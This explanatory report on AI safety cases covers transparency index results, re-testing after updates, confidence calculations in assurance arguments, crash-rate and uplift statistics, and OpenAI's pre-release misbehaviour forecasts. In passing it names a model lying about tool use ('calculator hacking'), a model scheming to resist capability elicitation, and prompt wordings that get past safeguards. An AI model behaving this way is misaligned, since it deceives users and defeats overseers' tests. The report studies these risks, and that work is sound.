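The ratings are their own judgement, so a count is a useful comparison. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score was 40.69 out of 100. They treated an evaluation as reproducible only if the company had released the code and prompts.

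Twelve companies published evaluations of their model's capabilities, and two of those were reproducible. Only four published risk evaluations when they released the model, and one was reproducible. Three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked, but none of it was reproducible. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

These figures support part of the thesis, since companies published much less about risks and safeguards than about capabilities. But few of the published results were reproducible in any category, and the numbers are too small to show a steady decline. The gap in reporting was larger. Nine of the 13 companies earned no credit for reporting risk results at release, although one of them, Google, did include weapons benchmarks in its Gemini 2.5 Pro report. Wan and colleagues suggest that this is because capability scores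 help to sell a model, while risk findings could expose the company to lawsuits. Outsiders can also run a public benchmark on any model they can use, even if the company withholds its own code, but they cannot run a private weapons test.

The index is weaker evidence that transparency is declining. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a fall of 9 points, but the index's average fell by 17, from 58 in 2024. Wan and colleagues had replaced 55 of the 100 indicators and kept only nine unchanged, partly to make the standard stricter. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%. Some companies did disclose less than before, but how much of the 17-point fall this explains is unknown.

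In October 2026, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still treated this edition as the current one. A newer index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades companies' safety practices. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that no company scored above a C+ and that the evaluators found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments. These findings are worrying, but they do not show which of the companies' claims an outsider could reproduce.

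Vishwarupe and colleagues' best example is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two British institutes published their own evaluations. Outsiders still could not reproduce the safety results, because Anthropic redacted key sections of the risk assessment and relied largely on internal methods. But readers could compare Anthropic's findings with the independent ones, so reproducibility is only one form of scrutiny.

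### When the model changes

A developer that has kept these records can use them to find which parts of a safety case a new version of the system affects. Lee and colleagues propose software that updates the case after each round of design or testing and keeps the links between risks, controls and results. Government assessors or accredited outsiders would check each version of the case, and a registry would store the approved versions so that auditors could see what had changed.

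In the cyber example, the developer would have to repeat different tests after different changes:

| Change | Test again | Usually still valid |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Every test run on the old checkpoint, including tests of refusals and behaviour | The apprentices' scores and the threshold |
| New tools for the model | Hacking ability, and whether monitoring covers the new tools | Security of the stored model weights |
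| A new content filter | Tests of the safeguards | Hacking scores obtained with filters off |
| A better way of prompting the model | Hacking ability, and resistance to misuse by that method | The apprentices' scores |
| A new group of users | Attack scenarios and the choice of threshold | Scores for the unchanged model |

Because of the fourth row, the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched needs renewing even if the model stays the same. STREAM asks developers to predict how much better the model might perform within three to six months, or within 12 to 24 months if people can download it.

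Repeating every test is expensive, so a developer may prefer to argue that the new version is about as capable as the old one, though small increases can add up. Suppose a model solves 12 hacking tasks and each update lets it solve two more. No single step looks alarming, but after four updates the model solves 20, matching the apprentices, and the inability argument fails. McCaslin and colleagues warn of this "ratcheting" effect when developers compare models only with other models. The developer should compare each version with the fixed threshold of 20 as well as with its predecessor.

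Repeated tests can also mislead if the new version has trained on the questions. This might make a hacking test overstate the danger, but it could make the model look safer than it is on a refusal test. The developer would need to check the training data for the test questions or write new ones.

A deployer has a harder job because it may not know that the model has changed. All 13 companies in the Transparency Index published a change log, but at least six, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, disclosed no protocol for numbering and retiring versions, so a customer may struggle to confirm which version it is using. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) notes that limited access to models makes customers depend more on their own testing and monitoring. A bank, for example, could run a fixed set of test questions every week. A sudden shift in the scores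 would suggest that the model or its settings had changed, and the bank could then ask the supplier which safety tests it had repeated.

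## Putting a probability on the argument

A reader who has traced every claim in a safety case to its evidence still has to decide how much to believe the top claim. Some safety engineers express their remaining doubts as probabilities and use them to calculate how confident a decision-maker should be. Others think this calculation misleads more than it helps.

### Inside the claim, outside it, or through a standard

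Barrett and colleagues distinguish three places to put a probability. The developer can write it into the claim, for example that the yearly chance of cyber misuse causing a billion dollars of damage is below 1 in 1,000. To support this internal probability, the developer needs evidence about how often harm occurs.

An external probability measures an assessor's belief in the argument. The claim is still stated in words, as in the cyber template, and the assessor adds that they are, say, 95% confident that it is true.

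The indirect route is to meet a standard. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, requires more work where a failure would be more dangerous. Rushby (2017), a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, counted 71 objectives for the most critical software and 69, 62 and 26 for the levels below. A manufacturer that meets the objectives for its level can claim the matching degree of safety. Barrett and colleagues found no such standard for frontier AI in early 2025, which left each developer to decide how much safety work was enough.

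The internal and external figures interact. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula for combining them:

overall risk = confidence × risk if the argument is right + (1 − confidence) × risk if it is wrong

Suppose a developer claims that the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 1 in 10 million. An assessor is 95% confident in the argument and thinks the risk would be 1 in 10,000 if the argument were wrong. The overall risk is then about 1 in 200,000, which is about fifty times the claimed risk, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong. A very low risk estimate is therefore of little use without very high confidence in the argument behind it.

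### Assurance 2.0

The external probabilities in Barrett and colleagues' work come from a method that Rushby and Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, introduced in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Its main rule is that assessors calculate a probability only after the argument has passed other checks.

They first check that the smaller claims together guarantee the larger one, which usually requires a side-claim stating the conditions under which the step works. Barrett and colleagues illustrate this by expanding part of the cyber template, which claims that a company can detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three sub-claims support it: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five, and the company withdraws the model within one more. These guarantee the seven-day limit only if no time passes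 between the steps, so that condition becomes the side-claim. A reviewer who suspects that executives' deliberations would cause a delay can dispute that side-claim.

Assessors then weigh the evidence. The probability of the claim after the test isn't enough to go on, because the claim may have been just as probable before. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with invented figures for software testing. Before the test, the software is about 98.5% likely to be correct, and after it passes, 99.5%. The test contributed little to the second figure, since faulty software would also have passed a third of the time. For the score of 12 out of 40, an assessor would ask how often a dangerous model would do equally badly, which might be quite often if the testers made little effort.

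The third check is the search for defeaters. An unresolved defeater leaves its claim and every claim above it unsupported. The developer may accept a small remaining doubt, but must show that the risk is low enough, given the chance that accepting it is a mistake and the worst harm that could follow.

### How confidence falls as the argument grows

After these checks, assessors give a probability to each component at the bottom of the argument and combine them on the way up. Barrett and colleagues used the two rules that Assurance 2.0 offered at the time. For *n* components, each with confidence *p*, they are:

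- **Product:** overall confidence = *p*ⁿ
- **Sum of doubts:** overall confidence is at least 1 − *n*(1 − *p*)

The product rule assumes that the components are independent, meaning that an error in one does not change the chance of an error in another. The sum of doubts does not need this assumption, because the chance that at least one component is wrong cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly write that this bound also needs independence. If the total doubt exceeds 100%, the sum of doubts gives a confidence of zero.

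The seven-day claim has seven components: the evidence for each of the three sub-claims, a side-claim about each piece of evidence, and the side-claim about delays. Barrett and colleagues first tried illustrative values, including 60% for the evidence on detection, 90% for revision and 80% for withdrawal. The product rule gave an overall probability of about 20%, and the sum-of-doubts method gave zero.

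They then worked backwards from a target of 95%. Under the sum of doubts, the seven components can have 5% doubt in total, or about 0.71% each, so each needs a confidence of 99.29%. Under the product rule, *p*⁷ must equal 0.95, so *p* is 99.27%. Few people could honestly claim either level of confidence in a forecast of what executives would do in an emergency.

The seven components are also a small fragment of a full safety case. The table extends the calculation to larger arguments.

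| Components | Overall confidence at 99.3% each: product | Sum of doubts | Confidence each would need for 95% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 95% | 95% | 99.3% |
| 70 | 61% | 51% | 99.93% |
| 700 | 0.7% | 0% | 99.993% |

Both rules penalise thoroughness, because a developer who finds another condition and adds it to the argument gets a lower calculated confidence than one who overlooks it. Assurance 2.0 originally let assessors correct for this by adjusting the result by hand, but Barrett and colleagues point out that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to compare.

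### Two lines of argument and a shared mistake

Confidence can also rise if a developer has more than one way to support the same claim. Suppose it has two reasons to believe that its model cannot help amateurs attack a power grid: automated hacking tests, and a trial in which amateurs use the model against a mock utility. Either would be enough by itself, and an assessor gives each an 80% chance of being sound. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so confidence in the claim is 96%.

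Now suppose the same team ran both, and may have given the model poor tools each time. If this mistake accounts for half of the doubt about each line, there is a 10% chance that both fail because of it. The chance that both fail for separate reasons adds about one percentage point, so overall confidence drops to 89%. Further tests with the same tools could not raise it above 90%. If the shared mistake accounts for all of the doubt, the second line adds nothing and confidence stays at 80%.

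Bloomfield and Rushby handle this by making independence a side-claim. In their example, an assessor is 95% confident in software because of testing and 90% confident because of static analysis, which examines the code without running it. If the two methods are independent, together they give 99.5%. The assessor is 90% confident that they are, so Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the figures and get just under 90%. They conclude that diversity adds little when independence is doubtful. But their result is lower than the 95% from testing alone, which can't be right, because adding static analysis doesn't weaken the evidence from testing. Their formula gives no credit to either method if the two are not independent.

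### A panel of language models

Someone has to assign a probability to each claim at the bottom of the argument. Some are easy, such as the claim that a model scored below the apprentices, which follows directly from the scores. Others are forecasts, such as whether a company would withdraw a profitable product within a day.

Forecasters often use the Delphi method for such questions. Experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and told each to play one of 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The panel stopped after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below ten percentage points. The final average gave more weight to the copies whose answers changed least between rounds.

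To validate the panel, Barrett and colleagues gave it 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. All were posted after the model's training data ended, and all had known outcomes. The panel's estimates were less extreme than the Metaculus forecasts and better calibrated, meaning that events given a 30% chance, for example, happened closer to 30% of the time. The panel tended to be wrong more often when its members disagreed, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

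The panel then estimated how likely each of eight defeaters in the cyber template was to hold. It put seven between 62% and 73%, including 67% for developers having incentives not to shut a system down. It gave 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme to resist the extra training meant to bring out its abilities. Over ten repeat runs, the estimates had standard deviations of only 4 to 7 percentage points.

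That consistency is useful because outsiders can rerun the panel and challenge its instructions, which they can't do with a private meeting of company staff. But it is not evidence that 67% is correct. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) of NASA gave the extreme example of a method that always reports "medium confidence", which is perfectly repeatable but measures nothing.

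The 50 copies share the same training data, so if the model is wrong about how companies behave in a crisis, all 50 are likely to make the same mistake, and averaging their answers won't remove it. Giving more weight to steady answers doesn't help, because a copy can give the same wrong answer every time. A stronger model would probably forecast better, but its copies would still share its errors.

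The validation was also limited because good calibration doesn't show that a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. A forecaster who answers "40%" to every question is perfectly calibrated if 40% of the events happen. The Metaculus questions in the set also all had answers, but nobody may ever learn whether a company would have kept a dangerous product on sale.

### What the numbers are good for

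Rough probabilities can still help a developer decide what to work on next. After Barrett and colleagues allow for the side-claims about evidence, the three sub-claims of the seven-day argument have confidences of 48% for detection, 81% for revision and 56% for withdrawal. By the product rule, the overall confidence is 22%. Raising detection to 95% would bring the total to 43%, while raising withdrawal to 95% would bring it to 37%, and raising revision to 95% would bring it to only 26%. Fairly large errors in the inputs would not change this ranking. Barrett and colleagues suggest that safety teams also consider how likely each defeater is to hold and how much effort it would take to investigate, so that they find a fatal flaw early.

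A numerical target may also help a developer decide when to stop investigating. If a system is low-risk, its developer can set a modest target and stop on reaching it. The graded levels in DO-178C are based on the same reasoning, although that standard uses counts of objectives, not probabilities. Barrett and colleagues note that for the most dangerous systems, it may be clear even without a number that developers should make the greatest possible effort.

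Expressing probability in words also has dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, which was assessed as having a "fair chance" of success, a phrase that decision-makers understood differently. A percentage would at least have revealed the disagreement.

These are mostly arguments for comparing doubts. SRI's *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, an undated set of slides about software for building Assurance 2.0 cases, similarly recommends that assessors use the probabilities to track weak parts and compare arguments, but not to make the overall decision.

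### False precision

Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven, engineers had serious worries about how the seals in its booster rockets would behave in the cold, but could not quantify them. Bloomfield and Rushby write that managers relied instead on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty. Numerical estimates can be more persuasive than unquantified worries because they look more rigorous, even when there are no good grounds for them.

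In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) object that a probability does not show how it was estimated. An 80% based on years of data looks the same as an 80% based on a guess, and calculations treat them the same. They propose marking a claim true or false only if there is strong evidence, and uncertain otherwise. One uncertain claim normally makes the conclusion uncertain.

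In their example, a company wants to show that software finds cracks in photographs as well as human inspectors find them in person. The test results are good, but inspectors might see more cracks in person than in photographs, so the conclusion is "uncertain" until someone checks. This label is honest and hard to misread. But almost any safety case for a frontier model would be labelled uncertain, and the label would not help a company choose which doubt to tackle first.

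Another approach keeps the number but records how much evidence it is based on. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Three successful tests and no failures give an expected probability of 80%, with 60% belief and 40% uncertainty. With 79 successes and 19 failures, the expected probability is also 80%, but uncertainty falls to 2% because there is much more evidence, some of it unfavourable.

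Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their main rules for combining opinions assume independent evidence, and that this assumption is often false, for example when several measurements come from the same dataset or AI model. Most of the tests in a safety case about one model share a source in this way.

### Testing the formulas

Graydon and Holloway examined 12 published techniques for calculating confidence in an argument and published a shorter account of the work in 2017. Wherever they could, they reproduced the inventors' own example and then changed the inputs to see whether the answer still made sense. Nine of the techniques gave implausible results. Two of the other three had no worked example they could reproduce, and the third's example was unsuitable for this test.

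One technique gave 89.5% confidence that a system was safe when the assessor was 85% confident that the list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway cut the confidence in the list to 0.1%, so that the assessor was almost certain that hazards were missing, the technique still gave 86.4% confidence that the system was safe.

Another example had 21 hazards, and the evidence that engineers had dealt with one of them was very poor. The technique still rated the support for safety at 77% and the argument as acceptable, because the 20 good results outweighed the bad one. When Graydon and Holloway counted 19 of the well-managed hazards as one, the rating fell to 8%, although the system and the evidence were the same. A developer could therefore raise its score by dividing hazards into smaller ones.

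Few of the inventors had tested their techniques beyond their own examples. Graydon and Holloway found one experiment, with 31 master's students, and one survey, in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that a technique would make assessments more accurate. In a later study cited by Barrett and colleagues, 13 of 19 people who work with safety cases had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

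### Bloomfield and Rushby's reply

Bloomfield and Rushby accept many of these results but argue that they don't apply to Assurance 2.0. The other techniques use one calculation to decide both whether an argument is sound and how strong it is. In Assurance 2.0, an assessor who was almost certain that hazards were missing, or who saw that one hazard in 21 had no good evidence, would reject the argument before calculating anything. Their formula also multiplies by the confidence in the side-claim, so in the hazard-list example the result falls from 76.5% to about 0.09% when the assessor's confidence in the list falls from 85% to 0.1%.

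This handles the extreme cases well. It works less well for claims in between, because an assessor still has to decide when a doubtful claim counts as true, and Bloomfield and Rushby set no threshold. One assessor might accept a claim at 75% confidence, while another might stop the assessment there.

A method can avoid Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples and still produce wrong numbers. They suggested more direct tests: whether different assessors reach similar figures for the same argument, whether different but acceptable arguments about the same system get similar scores, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report contains worked examples but no tests of this kind.

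The report no longer recommends the product and sum-of-doubts rules for general use, because both make confidence in the top claim very low almost regardless of the argument. It advises assessors to choose a rule based on how the parts of the argument support the claim. The table gives the results for three parts with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

| How the parts support the claim | Rule | Overall confidence |
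|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, and nothing is known about how their errors are related | Sum of doubts | 55% |
| All are necessary and independent | Product | 61% |
| Each step depends on the one before | Product, using 89% for the second step if the first succeeds and 95% for the third if both do | 76% |
| Each covers a separate share of the circumstances | Average, weighted here at 50%, 30% and 20% | 86.5% |
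| Any one is enough, but their errors overlap completely | Highest single figure | 90% |
| Any one is enough, and their errors are independent | Product of doubts | 99.7% |

The same three figures give results from 55% to 99.7% depending on the rule chosen, so a reader needs to know the rule and the reason for it to interpret the percentage. A developer who wants a high number will be tempted to choose the rule that produces one.

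Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the weighted average for arguments that divide a claim by hazard, weighting each hazard by its share of the total risk. That works if the question is how the system would fare on one future occasion, when it would meet one set of circumstances. But a claim that the system can handle every hazard can't be more probable than its least certain part. If an assessor is 80% confident about one hazard and 95% confident about the others, they can be at most 80% confident in the whole claim, and a weighted average would give a higher figure.

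They also reworked the seven-day argument. The company has to detect the attack before it can revise the case, and revise the case before it withdraws the model, so they multiply the three confidences and get 22%, the same as before. The result is low in this example because the evidence is weak, and a better formula would not fix that.

Later work on AI has mostly not given a numerical probability. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, applied Assurance 2.0 to Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro is unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. They found unresolved defeaters and so did not calculate overall confidence. They compared how likely the test results would be if the model lacked the relevant abilities and if it had them, but reported the result in words, as moderate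 support for the claim that the model did badly on DeepMind's tasks and only weak support for the claim that it lacked those abilities in real use.

The reviewers gave no figures because the inputs were highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main dispute was about whether the tests measured the right thing. The two who did the weighing said that it forced them to examine the evidence from different angles, but that its outputs were not directly useful. A worked example in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) also gives no confidence assessment, because the case was still too immature.

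Bloomfield and Rushby now treat probability as a supplement to logic and the search for defeaters, useful for comparing arguments and for deciding where more evidence is worth the effort of gathering. According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby also advise developers who want to estimate how safe a system is to state the probability in the claim itself and argue for it there. Developers can then support the figure with data on failures, which an assessor's degree of belief cannot replace.

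## Putting a number on the risk

A developer that states a probability in its safety claim can estimate it in several ways. The developer can count failures if people have used the system enough for them to show up. It can split a harm that has never happened into a chain of events, estimate the probability of each link and multiply the results. If it has no data, it can ask experts for their judgement. Most risk figures for AI mix these methods, because a chain usually has at least one link that someone has to guess.

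### Counting failures

Suppose a model handles *n* test requests without a failure, and each request has the same chance *p* of causing one, independently of the others. The chance of a clean run is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small. If the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, a run with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

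A developer that wants to claim its model fails less than once in 10,000 requests therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials. Showing that a system meets the yearly limit of one in ten million in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues would take 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe.

Repeated tests are often not independent. In its leak test of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran each of 11 scenarios ten times. Treating the 110 clean runs as independent gives an upper limit of 2.7% on the leak rate. But ten runs of one scenario mostly show how the model responds to that scenario. Counting only the 11 scenarios raises the limit to 24%, and the right figure is somewhere between the two.

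The rule also assumes that the test requests resemble the ones the model will meet in use. Attackers break both assumptions, because they search for whatever makes the model fail, and once one of them finds it, others copy it. Suppose a certain wording gets past the safeguards every time, but none of the 30,000 test requests used it. The test gives an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate. If someone then posts the wording online and one request in 500 uses it, the model fails 20 times as often as the limit allows. Attackers can also keep trying. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a person who sends 10,000 independent requests has a 63% chance of at least one success.

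### Waymo's record

Driverless cars suit this method better. Other road users rarely try to make them crash, and human drivers provide a standard of comparison. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. It compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
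|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The human figures come from police records and state mileage data. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and it raises the human injury rate to allow for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. The figure for serious injuries is based on only about three Waymo crashes, while human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to judge fatal crashes separately.

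Outsiders can download the miles Waymo has driven in each city, a list of its crashes with the identifiers of the federal reports, and the data behind the human comparison. Several have analysed the federal reports themselves. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, took the reports for 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

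IIHS found that Waymo's rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 35% below it in San Francisco, but 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different kinds of crash over different years, but they give very different impressions of the cars.

The analysis is only partly independent, because IIHS had to take the mileage from Waymo, which publishes it voluntarily, and operators write the crash reports themselves. Other robotaxi companies publish no mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. As *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) explains, a count of incidents without a measure of use reflects both how safe a system is and how much people use it.

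Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, worked without the missing mileage by comparing the types of crash instead of their frequency. Jang used a language model to sort the federal reports from every operator. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car hit the other vehicle about once for every eight times it was struck. A journalist who read 78 reports of serious Waymo crashes found a similar pattern. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind (Understanding AI, *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, 2026).

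Jang also found that injury figures may overstate the safety benefit of driverless cars, because about half of the driverless cars in crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes that Jang compared and in 66% of the human ones, but the driverless figure was 44% when the car had passengers. Empty cars therefore explain about two-fifths of the gap. Waymo answers this kind of objection by noting that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes. Empty cars are thus unlikely to account for most of the benefit, though they may still inflate the estimated reduction in injuries.

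Some doubts are harder to settle by driving more miles. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so the cars on the road today may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles (Sataua 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo pools the miles from all its versions because splitting them would leave too few for each, and says recent miles make up most of the total.

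The record also covers only surface streets. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, after three drove into a construction closure and another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's crash rates on city streets were not evidence of how its cars would behave in a freeway closure.

Waymo writes a safety case to decide whether new software is safe enough to release. It uses its crash record only afterward, to check the reasoning.

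### Multiplying along a chain

When a harm has never occurred, there is nothing to count. Nuclear and aerospace engineers faced this problem in the middle of the twentieth century and developed probabilistic risk assessment, in which they divide an accident into smaller events, estimate the probability of each, and combine them. For the misuse of AI, a simple version is:

expected harm = attempts × success rate without AI × uplift × damage per success

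Uplift here is the factor by which AI multiplies the success rate. Take invented figures for amateurs who try to make a dangerous virus, and suppose that an assessor is 95% sure that each estimate is right to within a factor of three:

| Input | Best guess | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10 | 3.3 | 30 |
| Success rate without AI | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| Uplift | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
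| Deaths per success | 10,000 | 3,300 | 30,000 |

The best guesses give 150 deaths a year, of which 50 are due to AI. If the errors are independent, some cancel out, and the uncertainty grows with the square root of the number of inputs. Four inputs, each uncertain by a factor of 3, give a total uncertain by a factor of 3^√4, or 9, so the range is about 17 to 1,350 deaths. If the errors all run in the same direction, perhaps because one pessimistic expert supplied all four figures, the factor is 3⁴, or 81, and the range is about 2 to 12,000.

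Multiplying best guesses also understates the expected harm, because the total can't fall below zero but can rise a long way, and the few very bad outcomes pull the average up. If each estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the expected number of deaths in this example is about 280, nearly twice the 150 that the best guesses give. In that case, the higher figure is the one to compare with a limit on expected harm.

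Several recent projects have built chains like this for AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) contains nine, each for a different kind of cyberattack. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the general method in full. The researchers divided each attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the resulting damage. They combined the estimates using Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a value for each input from its range to produce a spread of outcomes. They found that AI consistently made attacks more effective, faster and able to reach more targets.

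The inputs to these risk models depend on an AI model's benchmark scores, so analysts can update the risk estimate when a new AI model comes out. But someone has to judge how a higher score translates into more successful attacks, and the simulation can't correct a bad judgement.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies a similar method to set limits on expected harm. It separates the harm that would occur without AI from the additional harm that AI makes possible, and accounts for how the developer releases the model. For biological weapons, the evidence was too thin to support a numerical limit.

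A chain also covers only the scenarios that someone thought of. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, classical probabilistic risk assessment assumes that engineers can identify most ways of failing in advance. This assumption fits language models poorly because people use them in open-ended settings, they can fail in ways that hide the error, and their reasoning is hard to inspect.

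### What a trial with 153 novices can support

Researchers have measured one input, uplift, in a real laboratory. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off.

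Only 4 of the 77 people with AI models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trial is too small to support a claim in a safety case that a model gives no uplift. With so few successes, the data are compatible with anything from a fall in the success rate of about three-quarters to a 2.6-fold rise. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, reliably detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate would take about 350 people in each group.

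The study found signs of a modest benefit. People with AI models got further in 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues monitored, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. Pooling the results across tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

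The trial provides good evidence against a very large effect. Four successes out of 77 put the upper limit on that group's success rate at about 13%, so the models of mid-2025 did not enable even a quarter of novices to complete the sequence. In the invented chain, if the other inputs stay fixed, replacing the guess of 1.5 with the measured 1.42 gives 42 extra deaths a year, with a range from 26 fewer to 162 more. A developer could therefore argue that uplift is below some ceiling, but not that it is zero.

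Even the ceiling applies only to the models and users tested. The novices had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with AI access never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and simplified some of the tasks. They warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Models have improved greatly since mid-2025, so a developer releasing a model in late 2026 would need a new trial.

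The trial also tested expert judgement. Subject-matter experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, had estimated beforehand that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. The true figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The estimates were too high by a factor of about two for the internet group and five for the AI group, and the second error is larger than the factor of three that the invented chain allows for. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% and 40.4%. But growing cells proved much easier for novices than expected.

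### Forecasts that can be checked

Most risk figures for AI are never tested against outcomes, but OpenAI has tested some of its own. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the method. OpenAI takes real conversations with an existing model, removes the last reply, and has the new model write a replacement. Another model then grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about tool use. The share of bad replies is the forecast of the rate after release. OpenAI later grades real conversations with the new model in the same way and compares the two rates.

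OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. Its forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. For kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by at least 1.5 times between releases, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, was right in 7 of the 13.

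This is an achievement, because anyone with the data can see how wrong the forecasts were. But the record is weaker than the median suggests. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues also tried assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation did better than this on 11 of 20 behaviours, but was no better overall. It did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed a lot, but nobody knows before release which behaviours those will be.

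The worst error was an underestimate, which is the more dangerous kind. "Calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 replies, 21 times the predicted rate of 1.7. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, and OpenAI can probably reduce those differences.

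The team made some of its forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the model's release. It registered a set of predictions in March 2026, then improved its method and registered new ones in April, when the model was public but no one on the team had looked at the outcomes. It later corrected two errors, both of which had favoured its own method. Williams and colleagues disclose all of this, which helps readers judge the forecasts.

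The forecast and the outcome depend on the same grader. If it misses half of the lies about tools, both figures are half what they should be, and the forecast still looks accurate. A small forecast error therefore shows that the simulated conversations resembled the real ones, but not that the grader was right about what counts as misbehaviour.

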